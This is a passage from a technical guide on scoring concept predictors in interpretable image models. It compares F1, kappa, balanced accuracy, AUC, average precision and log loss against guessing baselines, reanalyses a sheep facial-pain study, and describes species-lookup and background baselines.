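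A predictor that always answers "present" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). This is the most a guesser can expect, because answering "present" at random with probability q gives an F1 of about 2pq / (p + q), which rises with q. The guessing level is 0.18 for a concept with a base rate of 10 percent, 0.67 at 50 percent and 0.91 at 84 percent. Making "not black" the positive answer prevents a predictor that always answers "black" from scoring well. A then scores 0 and C scores 0.63. The average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, is also higher for C, at 0.76 against 0.46 for A.

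Always giving the same answer can inflate F1 even when the two answers are equally common. *M-ArtAgent* (2026), a paper on detecting influences between artists, uses a test set in which half of the correct answers are "yes". Answering "yes" every time yields an F1 of 66.7 percent, but a macro-F1 of 33.3 percent and a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

For example, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports a sparrow classifier's precision, recall and F1 for six concepts on 59 test photographs. Each concept is present in 29 or 30 of the photographs. These figures are enough to recover the counts, which give the classifier's false-positive rate and balanced accuracy, as well as the F1 of always answering "present" (own calculations).

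| Concept | F1 | F1 of always "present" | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buff breast | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| White throat | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Striped breast | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Solid belly | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Buff nape | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Brown crown | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

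Three of the six F1 scores are below what always answering "present" would get, and so is their average, 0.62 against 0.67. On one of the three, the solid belly, the classifier is still doing more than guessing. It marked 14 bellies as solid and was right about 13 of them, so its answers depend on something that correlates with the label. Its F1 is low because it missed more than half of the solid bellies. The striped breast has a higher F1 than the solid belly but a much lower balanced accuracy, because the classifier marked nearly every bird as striped.

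The brown crown looks like guessing on either measure. The buff nape looks worse than guessing, since the classifier marked it in 17 of the 29 birds that had the label and in 24 of the 30 that did not. Stephenson recommends a test of whether luck could produce such a gap. The test uses the natural logarithm of the product of the two correct counts (TP × TN) divided by the product of the two wrong ones (FP × FN). Guessing gives a value near 0, and the standard error is √(1/TP + 1/FP + 1/FN + 1/TN). Finley's value is 3.81 with a standard error of 0.31, which is far too large for luck. The buff nape's value is −1.04 with a standard error of 0.59 (own calculation), so 59 photographs are too few to say that the classifier has the concept backwards.

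### Scores that need no threshold

All the measures so far start from yes-or-no answers, and most models output a number that somebody then compares with a threshold. A, B and C could even be one model. Suppose it outputs only three values:

| Output | Black eyes | Other eyes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 706 | 26 |
| Middle | 94 | 54 |
| Low | 40 | 80 |

Answering "black" only for high outputs produces C's results. Answering "black" for middle outputs too produces B's, and setting the threshold below all three values, so that every answer is "black", produces A's. A balanced accuracy of 0.50 therefore shows that the answers are useless, but the outputs they are based on may still contain information about the eyes.

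AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, measures that information without a fixed threshold. It also equals the share of pairs, each with one black-eyed bird and one other bird, in which the black-eyed bird has the higher output, counting ties as half. There are 840 × 160 = 134,400 such pairs. The black-eyed bird has the higher output in 102,124 of them, and the outputs tie in 26,632, so the AUC is (102,124 + 13,316) / 134,400, or 0.86. A constant output ties every time and gets 0.5. If the dataset had ten times as many birds with other eyes, with outputs in the same proportions, the AUC would stay at 0.86.

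In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) chose AUC for this reason. They examined concept bottleneck models that learn from labels or similarity scores supplied by a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text. Most work on such models reports accuracy, which they call unsuitable for rare concepts. AUC also let them compare models that output yes-or-no probabilities with models that output similarity scores, which have no natural threshold. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* also scores its concept predictions by AUC.

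Average precision is more informative about the top of the ranking. An evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, notes the precision at each step, and weights it by the recall gained:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ,

where Rₖ and Pₖ are the recall and precision at step k. For the three-valued model this is 0.840 × 0.964 + 0.112 × 0.909 + 0.048 × 0.84, or 0.95. A constant output allows only one step, at which every bird counts as "black" and the precision is the base rate. The guessing level is therefore 0.84, and 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds. With "not black" as the concept and the ranking reversed, the same model gets 0.53 against a guessing level of 0.16. An average precision without its base rate is as hard to interpret as an accuracy without its baseline.

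Neither AUC nor average precision depends on whether the outputs are good probabilities, since both use only their order. Log loss does. It is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, here with base-2 logarithms, so that the unit is the bit. The best constant output scores the entropy of the base rate,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0.63 bits at 84 percent. If the three-valued model outputs the true frequencies, 0.96, 0.64 and 0.33, its loss is 0.41 bits, about a third lower. If it outputs 0.999, 0.9 and 0.01 instead, the order is the same and the AUC is still 0.86, but the loss rises to 0.72 bits. Someone who needs probabilities would be better off with the constant 0.84.

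A model's reduction in loss relative to the baseline can be reported as a percentage of the baseline's loss. Weather forecasters use "climatology", a forecast based on the historical frequency, as the baseline and call this percentage a skill score. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) relays an objection from the statistician Robert Winkler that the percentage is not a proper score. A proper score is one on which forecasters do best, on average, by giving the probability they really believe. The percentage fails because the baseline's loss in the denominator also depends on how the events turn out. With thousands of test photographs the effect should be tiny, and printing the two losses side by side avoids it.

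### Normalized average precision and the Broden concepts

A model that guesses has an average precision equal to the base rate, so average precision can't fairly compare a concept found in 10 percent of images with one found in 0.3 percent. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues needed such a comparison in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). Many methods explain a scene classifier through concepts, for example by tracing the output "bedroom" to "bed", which makes sense only if a model can learn "bed" at least as easily as "bedroom".

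They used normalized average precision, which Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai had introduced in 2012 for object detectors. Precision at any threshold depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

The normalized version calculates recall and the false-positive rate from the data but uses the same fixed p in the formula for everything being compared, so the guessing level is p. Ramaswamy and colleagues set p to 1/365 for one comparison and 1/200 for the other, to match the number of classes.

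The first comparison was between the 365 scene classes of the Places365 dataset and the concepts in Broden, a collection of images with labels for over 1,190 objects, parts, colors and textures. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the internal features of an existing image network. The median normalized average precision was 7.6 percent for the Broden concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes. On CUB, the medians were 2.3 percent for the 112 concepts and 65.9 percent for the 200 species.

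These figures are low, but a guess would score only 0.27 percent in the first comparison and 0.5 percent in the second. The median Broden concept therefore scores about 28 times as high as a guess, and the median CUB concept between four and five times as high (own calculations). The three-valued model for black eyes, which has an AUC of 0.86, would also score 2.3 percent with p set to 1/200. Its false-positive rate of 16 percent at the strictest threshold is tolerable when most birds have black eyes, but if only one bird in 200 had them, nearly all of its "black" answers would be wrong.

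The gap between concept and class scores is large, but the comparison favored the classes. The class scores came from networks trained on those classes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on features learned for another purpose. Some concepts had little more than ten positive images. Using features from a network trained on Places365 made no significant difference, which answers part of this objection. The results show that many concepts are hard to detect from such features, but a network trained on the concepts themselves might do much better.

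Individual explanations are more mixed than the medians suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ten random scene classes with the five concepts that mattered most in explaining each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9 to "screen door" at 9.6. "Water park" scored 38.3 percent, and three of its concepts were easier to learn, including "roller coaster" at 73.0.

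There seems to be no published replication of these medians. Later work has approached the question in other ways, mostly using AUC. Debole and colleagues found that labels from a vision-language model can differ considerably from expert labels, and that a model's accuracy on the final task is a poor guide to the quality of its concepts. That supports the advice to score concepts separately, but their AUCs can't be compared with the 7.6 percent. The two measures can give very different results. In another experiment in Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, on 32 concepts with base rates above 1 percent, the classifiers reached average AUCs of 0.92 on one dataset and 0.88 on another.

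### Objections to kappa and balanced accuracy

Critics of kappa complain that it changes with the base rate even when the predictor does not. The complaint is easy to test. Hold the recall and false-positive rate of B and C fixed and change only the share of black-eyed birds:

| Base rate | Kappa of B | Kappa of C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 84% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.38 | 0.29 |

C is well ahead at a base rate of 50 percent and behind at 95 percent, although neither predictor's ability to tell the two groups apart has changed. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.73 and 0.84. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who averages kappa over many concepts or compares it between datasets. It matters less when comparing two predictors on the same concept and photographs, because both face the same base rate. The Matthews correlation also depends on the base rate.

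A predictor can also have a positive kappa without being more accurate than a constant predictor. Kappa compares the predictor with random guessing that uses the same mix of answers, and such guessing is usually less accurate than a constant predictor. Finley's kappa is 0.355, but his forecasts are less accurate than never forecasting a tornado. Similarly, a model can beat a constant predictor on balanced accuracy but not on accuracy. The model in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, the sheep study covered in the next section, has a pooled accuracy of 0.801 against 0.869 for a constant predictor, but a balanced recall of 0.563 against 0.429.

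Balanced accuracy has different weaknesses. It gives the two groups equal weight, so one bird without black eyes counts as much as 5.25 birds with them. Whether that is right depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Balanced accuracy is also less certain than accuracy, because half of it depends on the smaller group. With 1,000 birds, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points for C's accuracy and 1.6 for its balanced accuracy. If only 20 of the birds lacked black eyes, the standard error of balanced accuracy would be about 4 points.

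For rare concepts, balanced accuracy can be high even when most "present" answers are wrong. Suppose a concept has a base rate of 1 percent, and a predictor finds 90 percent of the cases with a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, but only one in twelve of its "present" answers is correct. AUC has the same weakness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) finds that both measures fail its tests on unbalanced concepts (discussed in a later section).

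CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by Australian weather researchers, notes that when events are rare, Peirce's score approaches recall, because correct "no" answers are so numerous that the false-positive rate stays near zero. A forecaster can exploit this by warning more often. If Finley had issued 500 warnings instead of 100 and caught 45 of the 51 tornadoes, 91 percent of his warnings would have been false. Peirce's score would still have risen from 0.52 to 0.72, while kappa would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.13 (own calculations). Which score is more appropriate depends on whether a missed tornado is worse than dozens of needless alarms.

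Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. Moving the threshold turned B into C in the example above and raised balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.84, without adding any information about eyes. Training with class weights can have a similar effect. A comparison of two models is fair only if both thresholds were chosen by the same rule, on data outside the test set.

Doolittle had a more basic objection to such scores, including the one that became kappa. He thought it was a mistake to average successes on two quite different kinds of forecast, and wrote that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen thought that no single number could express the worth of a prediction. Stephenson's later arithmetic supports them. With the total fixed, a two-by-two table contains three independent numbers, so any single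 score discards some of the information.

Köppen preferred to list what happened after each kind of forecast. Tornadoes followed 28 percent of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9 percent of the others. In the bird example, B looks better by this method than by most of the corrected scores. B is right 91 percent of the time when it answers "black" and 67 percent when it answers "not black". For C the figures are 96 and 50 percent, so its "not black" answers are no more reliable than a coin toss, although C has the higher kappa, balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation.

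### Choosing a measure

Since B and C each come out ahead on reasonable measures, an evaluator has to decide first what the score is for.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Measure | Better of B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Does the predictor get more labels right than the constant answer? | Accuracy above baseline | B |
| Do its answers separate examples with and without the concept, at any base rate? | Balanced accuracy, or recall minus false-positive rate | C |
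| How far can a user trust a particular answer? | Share correct among "present" and among "absent" answers | C for "black", B for "not black" |
| How well does it find the rarer answer? | F1 with that answer as the positive one, beside 2p / (1 + p) | C |
| Do the outputs contain any information before anyone sets a threshold? | AUC | Equal, if they are one model |
| How clean is the top of the ranking? | Average precision, beside the base rate | Equal, if they are one model |
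| Are the probabilities usable? | Log loss, beside the entropy of the base rate | Depends on the probabilities |

Balanced accuracy and AUC, together with the number of examples in the smaller group, are the most direct evidence that a model can tell black eyes from other eyes. Kappa and the Matthews correlation are convenient summaries for one concept on one dataset. Normalized average precision is useful for comparing concepts with very different base rates, as long as the fixed base rate appears next to the result. Publishing the four counts for each concept takes one line of a table and lets readers compute every score in the first four rows themselves.

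## A published evaluation worked through: pain signs in sheep faces

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, by Alam Noor and Miguel Gutiérrez Gaitán (September 2026), is one of the few papers on concept predictors that print enough numbers for a reader to recompute the result for every concept. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán argue that their model has learned its concepts even though its concept accuracy is lower than a constant predictor's. Their counts support this for ears and eyes but not for noses.

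### The dataset and the model

The concepts come from the Sheep Pain Facial Expression Scale, a checklist for judging pain from a sheep's face. *First steps in the development of an ovine proximal phalanx fracture*, a study of bone healing that used the scale, lists its five areas: eyes, cheeks, ears, lips and jaw, and nostrils. Observers rate the abnormal expression in each area as absent, partially present or present. According to *Animal-Based Indicators for On-Farm Welfare Assessment in Sheep*, observers agree well with each other after minimal training.

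Noor, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Sheep Facial Pain Assessment Under Weighted Graph Neural Networks*, built an image dataset from the scale by drawing boxes around eyes, ears and noses. Annotators assigned one of eight states to each region they could judge. Flat ears, open eyes and noses shaped like a shallow U are normal. The other five states, which indicate pain, are rotated ears, flipped ears, partly closed eyes, and noses shaped like a shallow V or an extended V.

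The 2026 study uses 1,941 of these regions, from 484 photographs. A photograph's pain label is the highest pain level among its regions, so knowing the state of every region is enough to know the label. Of the photographs, 334 are labelled as no pain, 126 as moderate pain and 24 as severe pain.

The model crops each region, and an image network turns the crop into a list of numbers. A step called message passing then adds information from the face's other regions. The model compares the result with text descriptions of that region's possible states and gives each state a probability. For each of the eight states, it keeps the highest probability found anywhere on the face. A linear classifier predicts the pain level from those eight numbers alone. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán trained the model on the pain labels and the region labels together, with equal weight.

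They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the photographs into five parts and using each part once to test a model trained on other parts. Every region therefore has one prediction, from a model that did not train on its photograph.

### Separating ears, eyes and noses

The model's concept accuracy, pooled over all regions, is 0.801. A constant predictor that always predicts the most common state for each part of the face scores 0.869. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán explain that the model is slightly less accurate on the common states but detects rare ones that indicate pain. As evidence, they report balanced recall, the average recall over the states, excluding the extended V, which occurs only once. The constant predictor identifies every instance of three of the remaining seven states and none of the other four, so its balanced recall is 3/7, or 0.429. The model's is 0.563.

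They also print the number of regions with each state and the model's recall for it, which makes it possible to check this explanation. For example, a recall of 0.324 on 34 flipped ears means that the model found 11 of them. Adding up these counts for each part of the face gives the following (own calculations):

| Part | Regions | Constant predictor correct | Model correct | Frequency baseline | Model's accuracy |
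|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 876 | 762 | 796 | 0.870 | 0.909 |
| Eyes | 733 | 629 | 674 | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Noses | 332 | 296 | 85 | 0.892 | 0.256 |
| All | 1,941 | 1,687 | 1,555 | 0.869 | 0.801 |

On ears and eyes, the model misnames 35 regions in a common state but correctly names 114 in a rare one, so it gets 79 more regions right than the constant predictor. On noses, it misnames 224 of the 296 shallow U's and correctly names only 13 of the 36 others, so it gets 211 fewer right. The noses alone bring the model's pooled accuracy below the constant predictor's. Without them, the model would score 0.914 against 0.865.

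Averaging balanced recall across features hides the same split. The model scores 0.61 on ears, against 0.33 for guessing, and 0.78 on eyes, against 0.50 for guessing. On noses, again without the extended V, it scores 0.31, against 0.50 for guessing (own calculations). The evidence that the model learned its concepts is therefore stronger for ears and eyes than the published average suggests, but absent for noses.

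Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán call the nose predictions close to uninformative, but they do not connect this with the low pooled accuracy. They blame the scarcity of painful noses. Scarcity could explain why the model misses V shapes, but not why it misses most of the 296 shallow U's. A model with no usable evidence about noses would normally give the most common answer and score about 0.892. Training used photographs from the three pain levels equally often, which made V shapes more frequent, but probably not more so than the shallow U.

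In a variant of the model without message passing, concept accuracy rises to 0.911, above the baseline. To reach this score, the variant must have been right on at least 48 percent of noses, even if it got every ear and eye right (own calculation), so accuracy on noses must have improved a great deal. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán reason that message passing blurs the concepts, because each region's score then reflects the whole face. However, a variant with three steps of message passing instead of one scores 0.913, although it should mix the regions even more. Mixing alone therefore can't explain the failure, and the cause can't be determined from the published figures.

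The failure also affected how the model predicted pain. In twelve test photographs that the two researchers inspected, the model labeled six of eleven noses "extended V", and annotators had labeled all six "shallow U". The linear classifier had learned to treat a high extended-V score as its strongest sign of no pain, although that shape indicates the most pain on the scale. The score may therefore contain useful information about noses but have the wrong name. A farmer who read "extended V" in the explanation would take a normal nose for a sign of severe pain.

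### What lift leaves out

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also report a "lift" for each state, which is the model's recall for that state divided by the state's base rate within that part of the face. The lift ranges from 3.5 to 8.3 for the four rare states that the model detects at least some of the time. They describe the base rate as what a constant predictor achieves for a state, but a constant predictor has a recall of 1 for the state it always predicts and 0 for every other state.

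The frequency-matched guesser, unlike the constant one, has a recall equal to the base rate. Comparing a model with that guesser is reasonable, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) recommends reporting this kind of baseline for measures that are sensitive to unbalanced data. But a model may name a rare state much more often than it occurs, which raises its recall. Someone who called a random half of all ears "rotated" would find about half of the rotated ones. Since rotated ears have a base rate of 0.091, this guesser would have a lift of 5.5, nearly the same as the model's 5.8.

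Lift also can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate, which is 1.15 for flat ears and about 26 for flipped ears, so it is a poor way to compare concepts. Flipped ears have the highest lift in the study, 8.3, but the model finds only 32 percent of them, compared with 53 percent of rotated ears.

The false-positive rate shows whether a high recall comes from naming a state too often. The study does not report it, but the counts determine it exactly for eyes, because an eye has only two states and every open eye that the model got wrong must have been called "partly closed". For ears and noses the counts set limits (own calculations):

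| State | Recall | Lift | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye partly closed | 0.587 | 4.1 | 0.025 |
| Ear rotated | 0.525 | 5.8 | at most 0.053 |
| Ear flipped | 0.324 | 8.3 | at most 0.068 |
| Nose shallow V | 0.371 | 3.5 | between 0 and 0.76 |

The model names each of the first three states much more often when it is present than when it is absent, so its answers clearly depend on something that correlates with the labels. The shallow V may be different. If the model gave that name to more than 110 of the 224 shallow U's it got wrong, it named the shallow V more often when it was absent than when it was present, which is worse than guessing despite the lift of 3.5.

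In data mining, lift usually means precision divided by the base rate, which does penalize a model for naming a state too often. For partly closed eyes, the model's precision is 61 out of 77, or 0.79, so this version of lift is 5.6. For the shallow V, lift could be anywhere from 0.5 to 9.5, where guessing would give 1 (own calculations).

### How much 34 ears can show

The recall of 0.324 for flipped ears is an estimate from 34 examples, and a different set of sheep would have given a different number. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the recall on similar photographs. If k is the number of examples found and n the number with the concept, the Wilson interval is

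(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4),

with z = 1.96. For k = 11 and n = 34 it runs from 0.19 to 0.49. The model might therefore find a fifth of all flipped ears or almost half of them. The intervals for all five rare states are these (own calculations):

| State | Found | Recall | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye partly closed | 61 of 104 | 0.587 | 0.49 to 0.68 |
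| Ear rotated | 42 of 80 | 0.525 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Ear flipped | 11 of 34 | 0.324 | 0.19 to 0.49 |
| Nose shallow V | 13 of 35 | 0.371 | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| Nose extended V | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.79 |

A more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is less reliable for counts this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations whose true scores they knew. With 100 examples, nominal 95 percent intervals of this kind contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula also fails at a recall of 0 or 1, where the estimated standard error is zero. For the single extended V nose, which the model missed, the interval would have no width, wrongly implying that the model can never find one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and the Python library SciPy can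 calculate both.

The result for the extended V would mean little even with a better formula. The dataset contains only one nose with that shape, so whenever it was in the test set, the training set had none.

The certainty of an evaluation depends far more on the number of examples with the rarer answer than on the total number of examples. The study has 1,941 regions, but the width of the interval for flipped ears depends only on the 34 flipped ears. To measure recall for flipped ears to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator would need about 340 of them. At this dataset's rate, that means annotating nearly 9,000 ears (own calculation).

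Medical researchers face the same problem when they test models that predict rare outcomes. *External validation of clinical prediction models* notes that these researchers often treat the number of patients with the outcome as the effective sample size. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, discuss a rule of thumb that calls for at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without it. They consider it only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. In the sheep data, only flat ears, open eyes and partly closed eyes meet this rule, and the last two are answers to the same yes-or-no question. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán similarly treat only the results for rotated ears and partly closed eyes as established among the rare states.

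### Comparing the model with the baseline on the same regions

On ears, the model scores 0.909 and the baseline, a constant predictor, scores 0.870. Both scores come from the same 876 ears, and on most of them the model and the baseline are both right or both wrong, so only the remaining ears are evidence of which is better. The difference is 3.9 points, and its standard error would be 1.5 points if the scores came from two separate sets of ears.

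McNemar's test therefore uses only the examples on which exactly one of the two is right. If b is the number that only the model gets right and c the number that only the baseline gets right, the test statistic is

(b − c) / √(b + c).

If neither is better, each of these examples is equally likely to fall on either side, and the statistic lies between about −2 and 2 in 95 percent of cases. For small counts, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an exact version, which calculates how often b + c coin flips would split at least this unevenly. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test over a test that treats the two accuracies as coming from separate samples.

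Comparing two trained models this way requires their individual predictions, which papers rarely publish. For a constant predictor, the recall of each state is enough. The model alone is right on the rare states it finds, and the baseline alone is right on the common ones the model misses (own calculations):

| Part | Only the model right | Only the baseline right | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 53 | 19 | 4.0 |
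| Eyes | 61 | 16 | 5.1 |
| Noses | 13 | 224 | −13.7 |

If all regions were independent, chance could not plausibly explain any of the three results. With the unpaired standard error, the statistic for ears would have been only 2.6.

Detecting a small improvement over a baseline takes many more examples. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives the example of a 500-item test set on which only the first model is right on 6 percent of items and only the second is right on 4 percent. McNemar's test would detect this 2-point difference in accuracy only about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 items, it would do so nearly 80 percent of the time.

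#### Several regions from one animal

The sheep regions are not independent, because most faces show two ears and two eyes. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán describe two detections of the same part as repeated observations of one underlying state. The 34 flipped ears come from at most 24 photographs, because a flipped ear makes the pain label severe and only 24 photographs have that label. If the model always treated both ears of a sheep alike, the interval for recall on flipped ears would widen to at least 0.17 to 0.52 (own calculation).

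Several photographs may also show the same sheep. Noor and colleagues name the sources of their images but not the number of animals, so readers can't tell how common this is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such grouping tripled the standard error on a language-model reading test with many questions about each passage. If grouping had the same effect on the sheep results, the statistics for ears and eyes would fall to about 1.3 and 1.7, and neither improvement would be clear (own calculation). If the only grouping were two ears or two eyes per photograph, the statistics would be at least about 2.8 and 3.6.

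Miller's remedy is to add up the differences between model and baseline within each group before measuring how much they vary. With the animal as the group, the standard error of the average difference is

(1/n) × √(Σ (sum over one animal's regions of (d − d̄))²),

where n is the number of regions, d is 1 if only the model is right on a region, −1 if only the baseline is right and 0 otherwise, d̄ is the average of d, and the outer sum runs over the animals. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) likewise advises respecting the grouping of test cases when averaging their scores. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction is also unreliable on small datasets, so a few dozen photographs of three sheep would remain weak evidence.

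A wider interval doesn't help if photographs of the same sheep appear in both the training and test sets, because the model could identify the sheep and predict its usual label. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán balanced their five parts by label but do not mention keeping each animal in one part. *Sharing pain*, a study of pain in horses, reports that earlier researchers had already tested a sheep pain system on animals left out of training.

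#### Many concepts

An evaluator who tests many concepts separately will find some that beat the baseline by luck. If none of CUB's 112 concepts could be predicted better than its baseline, testing each at the 5 percent level would still produce an average of about 5.6 apparent differences.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. For three parts of a sheep's face, the statistic must exceed about 2.4 instead of 2. The results for ears and eyes both meet this requirement if the regions are independent. Holm's correction is never stricter than Bonferroni's and is often less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5 percent divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5 percent divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold.

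Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured the effect of these corrections. In simulations of four equally good language models, comparing every pair without a correction produced at least one false difference 19 percent of the time, and Bonferroni's correction lowered this to 4 percent. On real results from six models, 5 of the 15 comparisons were significant without a correction, and 3 were still significant after either one.

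These corrections apply to claims about particular concepts, such as "the model has learned rotated ears". A claim about the average over all concepts doesn't need them, because it involves only one test.

### Training without the concept labels

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also trained the same model on the pain labels alone. The linear classifier still predicted pain from eight numbers named after facial states, but training no longer taught the model to match those numbers to the states. Agreement with the pain labels (Cohen's kappa) hardly changed, going from 0.524 to 0.528, but concept accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.109.

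The classifier can use any information in the eight numbers, whatever they are called, so good pain predictions are no evidence that the names are right. This is true even though the pain label in this dataset follows directly from the states of the regions.

A score of 0.109 is far worse than choosing at random among the states that each part can have, which would score about 0.40 (own calculation). Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that the numbers are inversely related to the states they are named after, but a model could also score this low by giving the same answers for every photograph. Calling every ear "rotated", every eye "partly closed" and every nose "shallow V" would score 0.113 (own calculation). Recall and false-positive rates would distinguish these explanations, because only a model with its names reversed would name a state more often when it is absent than when it is present.

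The result also limits what a user can learn by changing a concept value and watching the output. An earlier version of the sheep model, which wasn't a bottleneck, failed that kind of test: it produced fluent explanations in clinical language, but removing a clinical description from its input changed its output by only about 0.0001. The bottleneck model would pass with or without concept labels in training, because the concept values are its classifier's only input. Passing shows that the number called "ear rotated" affects the pain prediction, but not that the number is related to the sheep's ears.

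## When the model guesses from the species or the surroundings

A concept predictor can score far above the constant answer by recognizing the species and giving that species' usual concept values. The frequency baseline doesn't detect this because it uses no information from the photograph. Detecting it requires baselines that each use one more piece of information, such as the species, the bird's other attributes or the background.

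### The species-lookup baseline

The species-lookup baseline is the score of a predictor that uses only the species of each photograph and outputs that species' usual concept values. An evaluator uses the training labels to record, for each species and concept, whether more than half of the photographs have the concept. For each test photograph, the predictor looks up the true species and outputs the recorded values. For AUC and log loss, which need a number, it outputs the share of the species' training photographs that have the concept. These counts must exclude the test labels, because CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, and including a test photograph could shift the prediction toward its own label.

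Suppose a share πₛ of the test photographs shows species s, and a share pₛ of those has the concept. If the usual values are the same in the training and test sets, the lookup's accuracy is

Σ πₛ × max(pₛ, 1 − pₛ).

Guessing the most common answer for each species never scores below the frequency baseline, because no other single answer is right more often for that species. It scores higher only if the most common answer for some species differs from the most common answer for the whole dataset.

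Moreira and colleagues' bird concepts give a small example with two groups, warblers and other birds, instead of 200 species. Warblers make up 12.63 percent of the photographs, and the published frequencies cover each group separately. I calculated the last two columns below.

| Concept | Frequency among warblers | Frequency among other birds | Accuracy of constant answer | Accuracy of warbler lookup |
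|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perching-like shape | 76.85% | 44.60% | 51.3% | 58.1% |
| Bill shorter than head | 75.44% | 53.31% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| All-purpose bill | 73.22% | 34.25% | 60.8% | 66.7% |
| Black eyes | 91.54% | 82.62% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Black nape | 18.86% | 27.58% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Black as primary color | 28.52% | 36.56% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Black back | 23.02% | 29.40% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
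| Average | | | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The lookup beats the constant answer only on the perching-like shape and the all-purpose bill, which most warblers have and most other birds lack. Black eyes are 9 percentage points more common among warblers, but "black" is the better answer in both groups, so the lookup does no better on eye color.

A predictor that gives warblers a higher score than other birds has an AUC of 0.54 for black eyes and 0.57 for the perching-like shape (own calculations). An AUC above 0.5 rules out a constant predictor, but it doesn't show that the model looked at an eye.

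The lookup is much stronger with all 200 species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that it scores 100 percent on species-level labels, because every photograph of a species has the same labels. Even a perfect score on these labels therefore can't show whether a model detects the concept or recognizes the species.

A real model doesn't get the true species name, so a second version of the baseline is worth computing. The evaluator trains an ordinary species classifier on the same photographs and looks up the usual concept values for the predicted species. A concept predictor that does no better than this adds little to a species classifier and a table of each species' usual values.

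When labels differ between photographs of one species, the evaluator can also remove the advantage of knowing the species by computing AUC only from pairs of birds of the same species. The lookup gives both birds in a pair the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. Any higher AUC must come from differences between individual photographs.

The same construction works wherever examples fall into groups. For the knee X-rays, the lookup would take the arthritis grade and return the usual clinical signs for that grade. For the sheep faces, it would take the identity of the animal.

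### Other concepts and the background

To build a co-occurrence baseline, the evaluator trains a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict one concept from a photograph's other concept labels, without using the image. Suppose 30 percent of birds have black wings, and 80 percent of those birds and 6 percent of the rest have black backs. Always answering "no black back" is right 72 percent of the time, while answering "black back" only for birds with black wings is right 90 percent of the time.

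The classifier's inputs should exclude alternatives from the same attribute group. Otherwise, it will mostly learn that a bird with a brown belly doesn't have a gray one. When labels are assigned by species, this baseline adds little to the species lookup, because a bird's other labels can identify its species.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A predictor for "red fruit" might have learned "circular fruit" instead, or might respond to the fruit bowl. It would be accurate as long as red fruit is usually round and usually sits in a bowl.

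A background baseline measures how well a model can guess the labels from the surroundings alone. The evaluator covers the object in every photograph, trains the same kind of model on what remains and scores it on the same labels. CUB includes a box around each bird, so the covering is easy, but a gray rectangle still reveals the bird's size and something of its posture. A cut-out along the bird's outline reveals even more. Covering the same large area in every photograph reduces the problem but hides more of the background.

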